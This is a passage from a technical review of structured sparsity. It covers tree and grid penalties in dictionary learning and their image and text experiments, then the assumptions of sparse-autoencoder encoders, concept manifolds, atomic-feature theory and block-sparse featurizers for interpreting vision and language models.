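Like the group lasso, the tree-structured penalty pushes whole groups to zero. Each group is a complete branch, so the remaining atoms form a smaller tree with the same root.

For one parent with coefficient p and one child with coefficient c, with both weights equal to one, the penalty is |c| + √(p² + c²). A coefficient of 4 on the parent alone gives a penalty of 4, while a coefficient of 4 on the child alone gives 8, because the child belongs to both groups. If the child's coefficient is already 4, giving the parent a coefficient of 3 raises the penalty only from 8 to 9. Atoms near the root therefore add less to the penalty than atoms below them, and they add even less when an atom below them is already active.

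### Shrinking from the leaves to the root

The algorithm computes a code in many small steps. Each step changes the code to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks it as the group lasso does, but with Ω in place of the sum of block lengths. The group lasso's blocks can shrink separately, but the groups in a tree overlap. Jenatton and colleagues proved that applying the group lasso's shrinkage to one group at a time still gives the exact answer, as long as each group comes after the groups inside it. Each shrinkage therefore takes a single pass from the leaves to the root.

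If a parent atom has coefficient 2, its child has coefficient 1 and θ = 0.5, the first step shrinks the child's own group, turning (2, 1) into (2, 0.5). The second step shrinks the group containing both atoms, whose coefficients now have length √4.25, or about 2.06. This multiplies both coefficients by 1 − 0.5/2.06, or about 0.76, which gives (1.51, 0.38). If the child starts at 0.4 instead, the first step reduces it to zero, and the second turns (2, 0) into (1.5, 0).

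The order works because the parent's step does not undo the correctness of the child's step. The child's step is correct if the amount it removed has size 0.5 and the same sign as what remains, or if nothing remains and it removed no more than 0.5. The parent's step then multiplies the whole group by one factor, which cannot change the sign of the child's coefficient or make it nonzero again, so the condition still holds.

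The opposite order fails. Shrinking the larger group first gives (1.55, 0.78), and then shrinking the child gives (1.55, 0.28). The first step subtracted a vector parallel to (2, 1), but the final code is no longer parallel to it. The quantity to minimise, ½‖v − u‖² + θΩ(v) with u = (2, 1), is 1.289 for this code and 1.281 for the correct one.

The number of operations in the single pass is proportional to the number of atoms. The pass took about 0.013 seconds for an image with 262,144 coefficients, but plain L1 was seven or eight times faster.

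The rule that a child needs an active parent still allows the parent to contribute almost nothing. With θ = 0.5, for example, a parent of 0.1 and a child of 2 shrink to about 0.07 and 1.00. Jenatton and colleagues also point out that the rule can break if coefficients must be non-negative. A parent of −0.1 then becomes zero before the shrinkage begins, and the child stays active without it. A sparse autoencoder with a ReLU also has non-negative codes, so adding this penalty would not guarantee the rule.

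### Overlapping neighbourhoods on a grid

For a grid, the groups are neighbourhoods of atoms. Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues (2011), in *Convex and Network Flow Optimization for Structured Sparsity*, placed 400 atoms on a 20 × 20 grid whose opposite edges were joined. They made every 3 × 3 square a group, so each atom belonged to nine groups. A second dictionary used 4 × 4 squares. They trained both on 100,000 patches of photographs and got smooth maps of edge detectors, much like those of topographic ICA.

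The shrinkage step is harder on a grid because neighbouring squares overlap without either containing the other, so no leaves-to-root order exists. For example, suppose three atoms in a row have groups {1,2} and {2,3}, the code is (1, 1, 1) and θ = 0.5. Shrinking the left group first gives about (0.65, 0.38, 0.58), and shrinking the right group first gives the mirror image. Neither result is correct, because the problem is symmetric and has only one solution, which must therefore be symmetric too.

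Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues (2010), in *Network Flow Algorithms for Structured Sparsity*, solved a variant that measures a group by its largest coefficient instead of its length. Each group's fixed amount of shrinkage is divided among its members, and an atom's total shrinkage is the sum of its shares from all the groups that contain it. Finding the best division is a minimum-cost flow problem, like routing goods through a network with limited capacities, and they gave an exact algorithm for it. The algorithm took four to six seconds on an image of 262,144 coefficients with 2 × 2 neighbourhoods, while the tree version of the same variant took 0.02 seconds.

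Measuring each group of coefficients by its ordinary (Euclidean) length worked better for topographic dictionaries, but Mairal and colleagues knew of no efficient exact method for solving problems with this penalty. They gave each group a separate copy of its coefficients, shrank the copies separately, and repeatedly brought them back into agreement. This procedure converges, but its approximate solutions often contain small nonzero values instead of zeros.

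The learned grids were published as pictures, without a comparison of their reconstruction error with that of a flat dictionary. All the numerical comparisons for learned dictionaries involve trees.

### Image patches with missing pixels

The main test was to fill in missing pixels. Jenatton and colleagues took 100,000 patches of 8 × 8 pixels from photographs, gave each a mean of zero and a length of one, and learned dictionaries from half of them. They then deleted 50% to 90% of the pixels in the test patches. The algorithm was given the locations of the missing pixels, computed a code from the remaining ones, and used the complete atoms to fill in the rest. For simplicity, they measured each group by its largest coefficient, which lets a parent's coefficient grow to the size of its child's without increasing the penalty.

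They tried 21 trees with three or four levels and at most 401 atoms. For each tree, they also trained a flat L1 dictionary with the same number of atoms. They repeated everything four times and used separate validation patches to choose the tree and the penalty strength. The table gives the squared error times 100, on a scale where a blank reconstruction would score 100.

| Missing pixels | Flat dictionary | Tree dictionary | Reduction in error |
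|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.3 | 18.6 | 3.6% |
| 60% | 26.8 | 25.7 | 4.1% |
| 70% | 36.7 | 35.0 | 4.6% |
| 80% | 50.6 | 48.0 | 5.1% |
| 90% | 72.1 | 65.9 | 8.6% |

The tree dictionary had the lower error every time, by more than the variation between runs. The gain was largest with 90% of the pixels missing, when only about six of the 64 remain and the code depends heavily on the penalty. When half the pixels remain, the data mostly determine the code and the tree makes little difference.

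With 90% of the pixels missing, Jenatton and colleagues compared each of the three-level trees with a flat dictionary of the same size. The tree was significantly better at every size from 16 to 401 atoms, so the result did not depend on one particular tree. But the range of shapes was narrow, because every tree had a single root and all the atoms on a level had the same number of children. The researchers did not try lopsided trees, and they say that dictionary learning by itself has no mechanism for choosing the shape.

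Mairal and colleagues started with a large tree and pruned it during training, so the data partly determined its shape. An extra penalty removed branches for all patches at once. On patches with heavy noise, the pruned tree did significantly better than both fixed trees and flat dictionaries for some dictionary sizes. At lower noise they saw no significant improvement. Pruning can only remove branches, so it can't find an arrangement that the designer's original tree did not contain.

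### Topics in text

For text, each document is a list of word frequencies and each atom is a topic, a distribution over words. Jenatton and colleagues trained a tree of 13 topics on 1,714 papers from NIPS, a machine learning conference. The root collected common function words, and topics further down matched fields such as neuroscience and optimization. The penalty largely explains the position of the function words, because a document that uses any topic will normally use the root as well, which makes the root the natural place for words that all documents share. The match with fields is more informative because the penalty contains no information about them.

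In a second test, a classifier used only a post's topic coefficients to predict whether it came from a newsgroup about atheism or one about religion. Jenatton and colleagues tried binary trees with 3 to 63 topics. Tree and flat dictionaries performed similarly, and both did better than three other methods of compressing the posts. A classifier that used all 13,312 words did best, with 90.9% accuracy. The researchers still prefer the tree because they find its topics easier to interpret, though they did not measure this.

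### What a lower error shows about images

In the trees learned from photographs, coarse patterns were often near the root and fine ones near the leaves, and children often looked like sharper versions of their parents. This hierarchy comes partly from the penalty, which ensures that the root is a general-purpose atom. The photographs determine only what that atom looks like. Jenatton and colleagues say that learned atoms will "self-organize to match the prior", and count this as an advantage of the method. Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity*, say that atoms can adapt even to "an arbitrary structure".

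The reconstruction errors are better evidence than the pictures, because the penalty cannot guarantee a low error on new patches. Some property of photographs must make the tree penalty suit them better than L1, but that property need not be a hierarchy. *Learning with Structured Sparsity* (2009) cites a theory that the group lasso outperforms L1 when a signal is concentrated in a few groups. Outperforming L1 does not prove that the signal has the assumed structure, however, because an incorrect structure can still approximate the signal better than no structure.

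An alternative explanation is that some atoms are needed more often than others to represent photographs. L1 penalizes all atoms equally, whereas the tree penalty penalizes deep atoms more heavily. A flat dictionary with a separate weight for each atom could do the same without linking any atom to another. Jenatton and colleagues did not compare the tree penalty with these separate weights on learned dictionaries, but a version of that comparison exists for wavelets.

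Wavelets are a fixed dictionary of patterns at several scales. Each coarse wavelet covers roughly the same area as four finer ones, so the tree is known in advance. Jenatton and colleagues added noise to 12 standard test images, then removed it by shrinking the wavelet coefficients with either a tree penalty or an L1 penalty. The tree penalty worked better at every noise level. With one common type of wavelet, its advantage grew from 0.4 decibels at the lightest noise to 1.7 at the heaviest. A gain of one decibel means about 20% less squared error.

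Shervashidze and Bach (2015), in *Learning the Structure for Structured Sparsity*, then tested a flat model that used the noisy patches to learn one weight per coefficient. The table lists its squared error on four images, in thousands.

| Image | L1 | Flat with learned weights | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbara | 176.7 | 163.3 | 155.3 |
| House | 102.1 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| Fingerprint | 250.0 | 195.0 | 214.9 |
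| Lena | 106.6 | 89.5 | 88.7 |

On House and Lena, the weights alone gave nearly all of the tree's improvement over L1. On Fingerprint they did much better than the tree, and on Barbara somewhat worse. The flat model differs from L1 in other ways too, but with equal weights it did about as badly as L1, so the weights explain most of the gain. At least for wavelets, much of the apparent benefit of hierarchy may therefore come from treating coefficients unequally. Shervashidze and Bach also used their method to search for groups. The groups it found tended to combine one to three of the coarsest wavelets with one or two finer ones, instead of following complete paths down the tree.

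Mairal and colleagues found a second alternative when they repeated the wavelet experiment with a grid. Their groups were 2 × 2 squares of neighbouring wavelets, with no relation between parents and children. At medium noise, L1 reached 25.68 decibels, the tree 26.77 and the grid 27.07 (higher is better). The grid also came first at the other noise levels, though by only 0.07 decibels at the heaviest. Since both structures beat L1 on the same coefficients, beating L1 is not enough to establish that the coefficients are organized as a tree or as a grid. They may well have some of both kinds of dependence, but the comparison with L1 does not show which is more important.

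Shervashidze and Bach show on artificial data that the strength of one penalty term can determine which structure a method finds. They generated pairs of numbers, some from two independent sources and others from one source that drove both numbers. Their method could explain the pairs with single variables, with a group of two, or with a mixture. It explained everything with single variables when it lacked an extra term favouring strong sparsity among groups, and everything with the group when that term was too strong, whatever the true source. It correctly identified strong signals of both kinds only at intermediate strengths, and the researchers could recognise that range because they had generated the data.

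## What a flat dictionary already assumes

The experiments on trees and grids used flat dictionaries as the baseline. A flat dictionary sets no relations among its atoms, but its encoder still limits which activations can switch an atom on. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that this limit determines which concepts an SAE can isolate.

### Projection sets and receptive fields

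An SAE's encoder works in two steps. It computes a score for every atom, v = W(x − b) + c, and then replaces the list of scores with the nearest list in some fixed set S:

z = the s in S that minimises ‖s − v‖²

Hindupur and colleagues call S the projection set. For ReLU, S contains every list without negative entries, so the scores (3, −1, 2) become (3, 0, 2). For TopK with k = 1, S contains the lists with no negative entries and at most one positive entry, so the same scores become (3, 0, 0). A third common encoder, JumpReLU, combines two projections of this kind. It sets scores below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

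The encoder also fixes the shape of each atom's receptive field, which is the set of activations that give the atom a positive coefficient. A ReLU atom is active in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU moves the boundary but keeps it flat. Under TopK, an atom's score must also be among the k highest. If the encoder adds no offsets, doubling an activation doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so only the activation's direction matters. The receptive field is then a set of wedges that meet at the origin.

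An atom responds to a single concept only if its receptive field contains that concept's activations and excludes those of all other concepts. Every encoder therefore implies an assumption about how concepts are arranged in activation space, a correspondence that Hindupur and colleagues call a duality. ReLU and JumpReLU suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. TopK suits concepts that differ in direction and, because k is the same for every input, need about the same number of dimensions.

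Suppose three concepts lie along one direction, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. A half-space on this line is everything above a threshold or everything below one, so it can isolate the first concept or the third, but not the second. TopK without offsets can't isolate any of them, since all three point the same way.

### An encoder that measures distance

Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE, in which each atom has a location wᵢ in activation space. The encoder computes the squared distance from the activation to every location, multiplies the distances by −λ, and finds the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to one. With locations at 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 2, an activation at 2 gets the code (0, 1, 0) and an activation at 1.4 gets (0.7, 0.3, 0). The middle atom is active only between 1.25 and 2.75, so it isolates the middle concept. The number of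 active atoms can also vary between inputs.

The first test compared four encoders (ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE) on clusters of points in a plane, only some of which a straight line could separate from the rest. Atoms were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms scored 1 on a separable cluster but never above 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK did fairly poorly on both, and SpaDE scored 1 on both. A second test used five clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, while the other encoders used more atoms for clusters with more dimensions.

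Hindupur and colleagues built the data to violate the older encoders' assumptions, so these results mainly confirm the geometry. They also trained SAEs on two real networks. In a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE had atoms that picked out parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. In DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE had the most selective atoms for all ten object classes they tried, with perfect scores for a few, such as the French horn. In a companion article, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), they conclude that the usual plots of reconstruction error against sparsity can't show which concepts an SAE can extract.

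However, all of these tests used concepts that exclude each other. A word in the grammar has one part of speech, and an image in the test set has one class. Hindupur and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it is a serious one for SpaDE, which describes an activation as a weighted average of nearby points. If an activation is the sum of a weekday and a color, a point close to it represents that particular pair. Seven weekdays and seven colors make 49 pairs, but a dictionary that can add atoms together needs only 14 atoms to represent them all.

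In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), who include two of SpaDE's designers, prove a version of this objection. On activations from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, their SpaDE dictionary explained about 62% of the variance, while most of the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries explained about 85%. SpaDE replaced one assumption with another that seems to fit language models worse.

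### Concepts that lie on curves

A half-space or a wedge is a natural receptive field for a concept that is either present or absent. The days of the week fit less easily. If a network places them evenly on a circle, with Monday at 0°, each day is about 51° further round than the last. The circle lies in a plane spanned by two directions, and a day at angle θ has coordinates cos θ and sin θ. The first coordinate alone does not identify the day, since it is about 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday.

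A circle like this is a concept manifold, a curved set of activations along which one concept varies. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found the weekday circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with the help of flat SAEs, so a flat dictionary doesn't necessarily hide a manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues looked for more examples in Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote prompts that differ mainly in one quantity, such as temperature, age or year, and plotted the activations along their main directions of variation. Temperatures formed a curved line, years a helix, and colors a bowl-shaped surface. The curves alone are weak evidence, since any network whose activations change smoothly with temperature will trace some curve when only the temperature varies. The researchers got better evidence by moving an activation along the curve. The model's output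 changed smoothly too, for instance from words for cold weather to words for hot.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) addresses the dispute over the weekday circle using 6,720 sentences that express uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They are a useful test because a mixture of two separate day directions would fall inside the ring, while a network that uses the ring as a single scale might place the mixture on the ring between the two days.

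### Capturing a manifold or tiling it

Bhalla and colleagues propose a model in which an activation is the sum of one point from each of a few active manifolds:

x = m₁ + m₂ + … , with each mᵢ on its own manifold

If every manifold is a straight ray, the general model reduces to the ordinary dictionary model. The general version serves to define success, without a claim that real networks satisfy it. An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed set of atoms spans it and the encoder uses that same set for every point. The alternative is tiling, in which different atoms cover different stretches of the manifold.

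Tiling results from penalizing each atom separately. Coefficients in an SAE can't be negative, so covering a plane with two perpendicular axes takes four atoms, one for each end of each axis. On a circle of radius 1, a point in line with an atom has an L1 penalty of 1, while a point halfway between two atoms needs 0.71 of each, for a penalty of 1.41. Adding atoms lowers this worst case, to 1.08 with eight evenly spaced atoms and 1.01 with 24. A limit on the number of active atoms has a similar effect. With 24 atoms, the nearest one can rebuild any point on the circle with an error of at most 1.7%, which leaves the other active atoms free to represent other concepts. The group lasso penalty is the same all around the circle, so it doesn't favor tiling, and this is part of the case for the block-sparse featurizers of Fel and colleagues.

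Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on this circle. The SAEs tiled it, and adding atoms continued to bring small gains up to dozens of atoms. In a large dictionary, tiling a common manifold could leave too few atoms for rarer features. In one of their simulations, a single manifold took up so many atoms that a dictionary of 100 million learned only 3 million features.

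But the tiling stopped when Michaud and colleagues also varied the strength of the feature, placing points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the origin. The SAEs then learned about two atoms per dimension, one for each sign. This is probably because a ReLU atom's receptive field is a half-space, which can't cover the same narrow range of angles at every strength. An atom whose boundary cuts off a 45° arc of the circle of radius 1 cuts off about 125° of the circle of radius 2, and misses the circle of radius 0.9 altogether. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength the more realistic case, and leave open whether real SAEs waste many atoms on tiling.

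Bhalla and colleagues tested both artificial and real activations. Their artificial data contained 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, with four active at a time. They trained TopK dictionaries of 512 atoms on this data, with k between 3 and 25. The dictionaries captured the manifolds best at an intermediate k. When k was too small, unrelated manifolds shared atoms and the dictionary broke each manifold into pieces. When k was too large, many redundant atoms were active at every point, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. The best k depends on how many manifolds are active and how many dimensions each one has, and nobody knows either number for a real network.

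Five kinds of SAE were trained on Llama-3.1-8B activations from 500 million tokens. For each known manifold, a greedy search added the most useful remaining atom at each step and measured how well the chosen atoms reconstructed the manifold. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of atoms exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so none of the dictionaries had captured the manifolds compactly. Most atoms responded to a limited range of a manifold, such as one day of the week. These ranges were wedges for TopK encoders and had flat boundaries for L1 encoders, as the duality predicts.

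It is less clear that all these atoms are fragments of something larger. Several of the atoms for years were active on every tenth year, so they responded to the last digit. Such an atom could cover one part of a helix, but the last digit is also a useful feature for a language model to represent on its own. The experiment shows that the dictionaries use many local atoms, but it can't determine whether the network's own unit is the curve or the digit.

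### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest case for a flat list in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a network's representation of any input is exactly a sum of atoms from one list of M, with no negative coefficients and at most K positive ones, and that the atoms' directions differ enough for the coefficients to be recovered from the sum. Their first theorem also assumes that every combination of K atoms occurs, with enough variety in the coefficients. Under these assumptions, the list of atoms is essentially unique. No other dictionary can match the representations exactly with a smaller K, and any dictionary with fewer atoms needs at least 2K of them for some input. They concede that such a strong conclusion might count as evidence against the assumptions.

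In practice M is unknown and probably much larger than any SAE's dictionary, so the second theorem concerns dictionaries with room for only m of the M atoms and error within a constant factor of the best possible. Such a dictionary still approximately recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common.

Peng and colleagues explain the idea with an analogy to vocabulary. A person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could save effort by inventing one word for both. But that word poorly describes a tree without a sidewalk, and if such trees are common enough, two separate words work better. Similarly, a small dictionary does better with true atoms than with mixtures of them, as long as the atoms often occur apart.

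The guarantee is numerically weak. If the frequency of the nth most common atom falls as 1/n², a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about 10 times as many atoms, although SAEs trained on simulated data recovered far more than that. The theorem also requires that the designer set K correctly and that the coefficients of the active atoms vary freely over their whole range. A circle of fixed size violates the second condition because its two coordinates always satisfy cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the kind of manifold that Michaud and colleagues found SAEs tiling.

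Peng and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions. They trained TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector.

- If small dictionaries find true atoms, larger ones should find them too. About 70% of the atoms in dictionaries of 4,096 had a close match in every larger dictionary.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of atoms matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components.
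- Large dictionaries should contain both general features and the specific ones under them. On three known hierarchies, including one of places and one of species, average recovery at every level was best at the two largest sizes.

This stability is evidence because dictionaries that tile a curve can place their tiles differently each time, which would lower the number of matches. It isn't conclusive, since all the dictionaries used TopK and their agreement could partly reflect its assumptions. Principal components are a poor control for this because they aren't chosen to produce sparse codes. Peng and colleagues also say that the predictions still need testing on the internal layers of language models, which are the focus of most of the debate about manifolds.

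They answer the argument from manifolds directly. They gave one of the models all 366 dates in the form "[Month] [Day]" and identified twelve atoms related to months. The coefficients of these atoms, without their directions, were enough to recover the curved arrangement of the year. A flat dictionary can thus contain a manifold as a pattern of co-activation among ordinary atoms. Bhalla and colleagues could describe the same twelve atoms as tiles. Both groups expect many local atoms but disagree about whether the atoms or the curve should count as the basic unit.

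### Whether all assumptions are equally risky

ReLU, TopK and SpaDE each favor certain shapes, so a flat dictionary isn't a neutral baseline for judging a structured one. Defenders of structured dictionaries can fairly cite this against the claim that flat results show the network as it is.

It doesn't follow that all assumptions are equally risky, because some fix much more than others. TopK sets one number, k, for the whole dictionary, while a tree of 100,000 atoms gives almost every atom a parent before training starts. The risk also depends on the data. In tests by Sasaki and colleagues, a fixed grid did worse than ordinary ICA on independent components, but both missed a group of dependent ones.

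Some errors are also easier to repair than others. A flat dictionary may break a circle into pieces, but the pieces still reconstruct the activations, and post hoc grouping can sometimes put them back together. If a group-lasso block joins two unrelated features, their original directions can be hard to recover, because the penalty doesn't favor any particular axes within the block. But flat dictionaries also merge features. One atom in a 4,096-atom dictionary responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers, and Peng and colleagues found separate atoms for these in their largest dictionary.

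Order among atoms is stronger evidence about the activations in a flat dictionary than in one trained with an imposed structure. Neither L1 nor TopK rewards calendar order, so if the month atoms of a flat dictionary are in calendar order, that order comes from the activations or from how the researcher picked the atoms. In a dictionary trained with its atoms on a ring, some order would be likely even if the activations had none. A lack of visible order in a flat dictionary is much weaker evidence that the activations are unordered, because the atoms may tile the manifold in a way that is hard to see.

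A flat dictionary can also fail for a simpler reason than its flatness. In the experiments of Peng and colleagues, small dictionaries had an atom for words beginning with "a". In medium-sized ones, that atom stopped responding to many of these words, and atoms for more specific prefixes, such as "ab" and "ap", responded instead. The general atom came back in the largest dictionaries, and the problem disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller ones the same k as the largest, so this failure may not be a reason to impose a hierarchy.

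## Blocks of directions in vision models

To avoid tiling curved concepts, Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire designed dictionaries that limit the number of active blocks instead of active atoms. They published these block-sparse featurizers in June 2026 and tested them on vision models, where many concepts vary continuously. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun give the example of a tree, which can be a sapling or a redwood, green or bare, a birch or a pine.

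The designer fixes the blocks in advance, so evidence is needed that they fit the activations better than single atoms do and that each block corresponds to one concept.

### From manifolds to subspaces

Fel and colleagues start from the model of Bhalla and colleagues, in which an activation is the sum of one point from each of a few active manifolds. They also assume that each manifold lies in a small linear subspace, such as a line, a plane or a three-dimensional space through the origin.

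This assumption is stronger than it may look, because a manifold can span more dimensions than the number of quantities that vary along it. A single number locates any point on a circle or a helix (cos θ, sin θ, αθ), but the circle spans two dimensions and the helix spans three. A curve can keep bending into new directions, so one varying quantity could span dozens of dimensions, too many for a block of three atoms to represent.

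Fel and colleagues expect trained networks to avoid such curves. If the concepts active at one moment need more dimensions in total than the layer has, some must share directions and will interfere with each other. This gives a reason to expect small subspaces but does not measure their size. Fel and colleagues also suspect that blocks alone would be a poor fit for language or video, where order in time matters.

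Under the assumption, each subspace has r directions and a point in it is a list of r coefficients. An activation becomes

x = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … + D_Gz_G + noise

where D_g holds the atoms of block g, z_g holds their coefficients, and most of the z's are entirely zero.

### Deriving the penalty

Fel and colleagues derive their penalty from a spike-and-slab prior, which combines a fixed chance of being exactly zero (the spike) with an even spread over other values (the slab). Suppose that each block is active with probability p, independently of the others. If it is active, its coefficients are equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius R, whose volume is V. Suppose also that the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and that we know the dictionary D. The most probable code for an activation x then follows in three steps:

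1. An inactive block contributes a factor of 1 − p to the probability of the code, and an active block contributes p/V. Activating one more block therefore multiplies the probability by p/((1 − p)V).
2. The noise contributes a factor that falls as the reconstruction error grows, exp(−‖x − Dz‖²/2σ²).
3. Taking minus the logarithm of the product, dropping constants and multiplying by σ² gives the quantity to minimise:

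½‖x − Dz‖² + λ · (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log((1 − p)V/p)

With p = 0.01, R = 5 and σ² = 0.1, for example, λ is 0.69 for blocks of one dimension, 0.90 for two and 1.09 for three. The penalty for an activation that varies in three dimensions is 1.09 if one block covers them and 2.07 if three separate atoms do. Once a block is active, its coefficients can take any values in the ball without increasing the penalty.

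The derivation determines the form of the penalty but not its size. It compares a probability with a probability density, so λ depends on the units of R. This matters little in practice, because two of the three designs let the designer set the number of active blocks directly. The slab also doesn't have to be flat. A Gaussian slab adds a penalty on the squared length of active blocks, and a slab that falls off exponentially with length gives the group lasso.

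Fel and colleagues call block sparsity the prior "matched" to a sum of manifolds. This match is largely assumed, since the prior already makes each block switch on or off as a whole. The prior also doesn't favor curved structure within a block, so activations that trace a helix get the same penalty as activations that fill a shapeless cloud. Training therefore fits subspaces, and researchers see any manifold inside them only when they plot a block's activations.

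### Three designs and an earlier autoencoder

Finding the best set of blocks exactly is a hard combinatorial problem, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations:

- The Vanilla design has a free linear encoder and decoder and keeps the k longest blocks.
- The Grassmannian design also keeps the k longest blocks, but uses the decoder's own atoms as the encoder, apart from one learned scale factor. The atoms in a block must have length one and be perpendicular, and the training program restores this property every 20 steps.
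- The Group Lasso design shrinks every block by a learned threshold and adds the group lasso penalty to the loss.

None of the designs uses a ReLU, so coefficients can be negative and a block of two atoms can represent a full circle. With one atom per block, the Vanilla design becomes a TopK SAE that allows negative coefficients. This baseline differs from the block dictionary only in block size.

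In an earlier paper, *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders*, Theodosis, Tankala and colleagues (2021) used the group lasso's shrinkage step as the activation function of a small network and called it "Group ReLU". They proved that if the data come from a group-sparse dictionary and training starts close enough to it, gradient descent moves the weights to within a small distance of that dictionary. In simulations with 500 groups of two atoms and three groups active at a time, their autoencoder came closer to the true dictionary than an ordinary sparse autoencoder did.

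Theodosis and colleagues also trained on images of handwritten digits, with ten groups of 16 atoms. A standard clustering algorithm applied to the codes matched the digit labels for 74.5% of test images, compared with 54.1% for ordinary sparse codes and 54.5% for raw pixels. The autoencoder was trained without labels, so this agreement is informative, but they had chosen as many groups as there are digits. They worked on the images themselves, whereas Fel and colleagues apply the same principle to activations inside large networks.

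### Known manifolds in artificial data

For their first test, Fel and colleagues built artificial activations from 128 factors in a 128-dimensional space. Half the factors were line segments and half were curved shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each activation was the sum of four randomly chosen factors, with no noise added. They paired each factor with the block whose activity best predicted its presence, and measured how much of the factor's variance that block alone reconstructed (R², where 1 is perfect).

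The three block designs scored between 0.93 and 0.97 on average. An oracle given the list of active subspaces reached 0.99. A TopK SAE scored about 0.53, even though Fel and colleagues let it use as many of its best-fitting atoms as the factor had dimensions.

Fel and colleagues also improved two rival methods that use multi-dimensional units. SMixAE, a sparse autoencoder built from small groups of units called experts, rose from 0.71 to 0.85 when they allowed negative coefficients and selected whole blocks by length. MFA assigns each activation to one region of activation space. It scored 0.38 because a single region can't represent a sum of four factors, and rose to 0.88 when they used its subspaces as blocks and added them up. These changes help to separate the effect of block selection from the other details of the three designs.

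The artificial data follow the model's assumptions, since the activations are sums of a few independent factors and each factor fits in a subspace of at most three dimensions. The test shows that the algorithms can find blocks where they exist, but it does not show whether a vision model contains any.

The score also barely penalizes blocks that merge unrelated factors. A block that held two line segments would reconstruct each almost perfectly whenever the other was absent. Any given pair is active together in only about 2.4% of the activations that contain one of them, so merging them would lower R² by only about 0.02.

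Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) ran a similar test in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* and found a smaller advantage for blocks. Grassmannian blocks scored 0.77 and an SAE scored 0.36, but grouping the SAE's atoms post hoc raised its score to 0.65 when the factors were independent.

### The bits needed to describe an activation

The true factors in a real network are unknown, and reconstruction error can't rank the methods because larger blocks always reconstruct better. Fel and colleagues therefore compare description lengths, as *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) did for SAEs. By this measure, the better dictionary encodes activations to a given accuracy in fewer bits.

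To choose the accuracy, they rounded the activations of DINOv3 more and more coarsely. DINOv3 is an image model that turns each patch of a picture into 768 numbers. Linear classifiers trained on the original activations classified and segmented images almost as well on rounded activations that kept 80% of the variance. Estimating depth needed about 90%. The main comparison allows an error of 20%.

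The description length is then the sum of four parts:

- the labels of the active blocks, which take log₂ C(G, k) bits, where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks out of G
- the coefficients inside those blocks
- the residual, meaning whatever the blocks fail to reconstruct
- the dictionary itself, with its cost spread over all the tokens it describes

Choosing 10 of 1,000 blocks takes about 78 bits. If each block has three atoms, an SAE of the same size has 3,000 atoms, and choosing any 30 of them takes about 239 bits. The saving of 161 bits comes entirely from forbidding most combinations of atoms, so it would be the same for any way of dividing the atoms into threes. But a bad division leaves a larger residual, because the permitted combinations fit the activations poorly.

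The coding scheme also makes flat dictionaries look somewhat worse than necessary. It gives every set of 30 atoms a label of the same length, although the atoms that tile a circle are active only in certain combinations. Giving common combinations shorter labels would reduce the number of bits. It would do the same for blocks that often occur together, but the reduction would probably be larger for a flat dictionary whose atoms fall into natural groups.

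The published curves, however, make a different comparison from the 78-bit example. Along each curve, the blocks grow while the number of blocks and the number of active blocks stay fixed. In the example, this would mean comparing 10 of 1,000 single atoms with 10 of 1,000 blocks of three. The labels take 78 bits either way, but the block dictionary has three times as many atoms and uses three times as many coefficients. Its description is shorter because the extra coefficients reduce the residual by more bits than they add. This result holds for DINOv3, but it doesn't isolate the effect of grouping, since an SAE with 30 active atoms out of 3,000 would have the extra coefficients too.

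On these curves, Grassmannian dictionaries described DINOv3's activations in the fewest bits with blocks of two to four dimensions, and the best size fell as the number of blocks grew. But a Grassmannian dictionary with one atom per block is an unusual SAE, because its encoder can't differ from its decoder. The Vanilla design lacks this restriction, and its best block size was between one and three, so in some settings single atoms did as well as blocks or better. Fel and colleagues call the minima shallow and are more confident that blocks help in general than that any particular size is best.

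Neither the main experiments nor the appendices test random groupings. Assigning atoms to blocks at random before training would be uninformative, because the atoms have no meaning yet and any assignment is as good as another. One could instead shuffle the atoms among blocks after training and measure how much longer the description gets. That would test whether the learned groups matter to the learned dictionary, which they probably do, because the atoms adapted to their blocks during training. A more demanding control would train block dictionaries on artificial activations made only of one-dimensional features and check whether blocks of two to four dimensions still gave the shortest description.

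### How many dimensions a block uses

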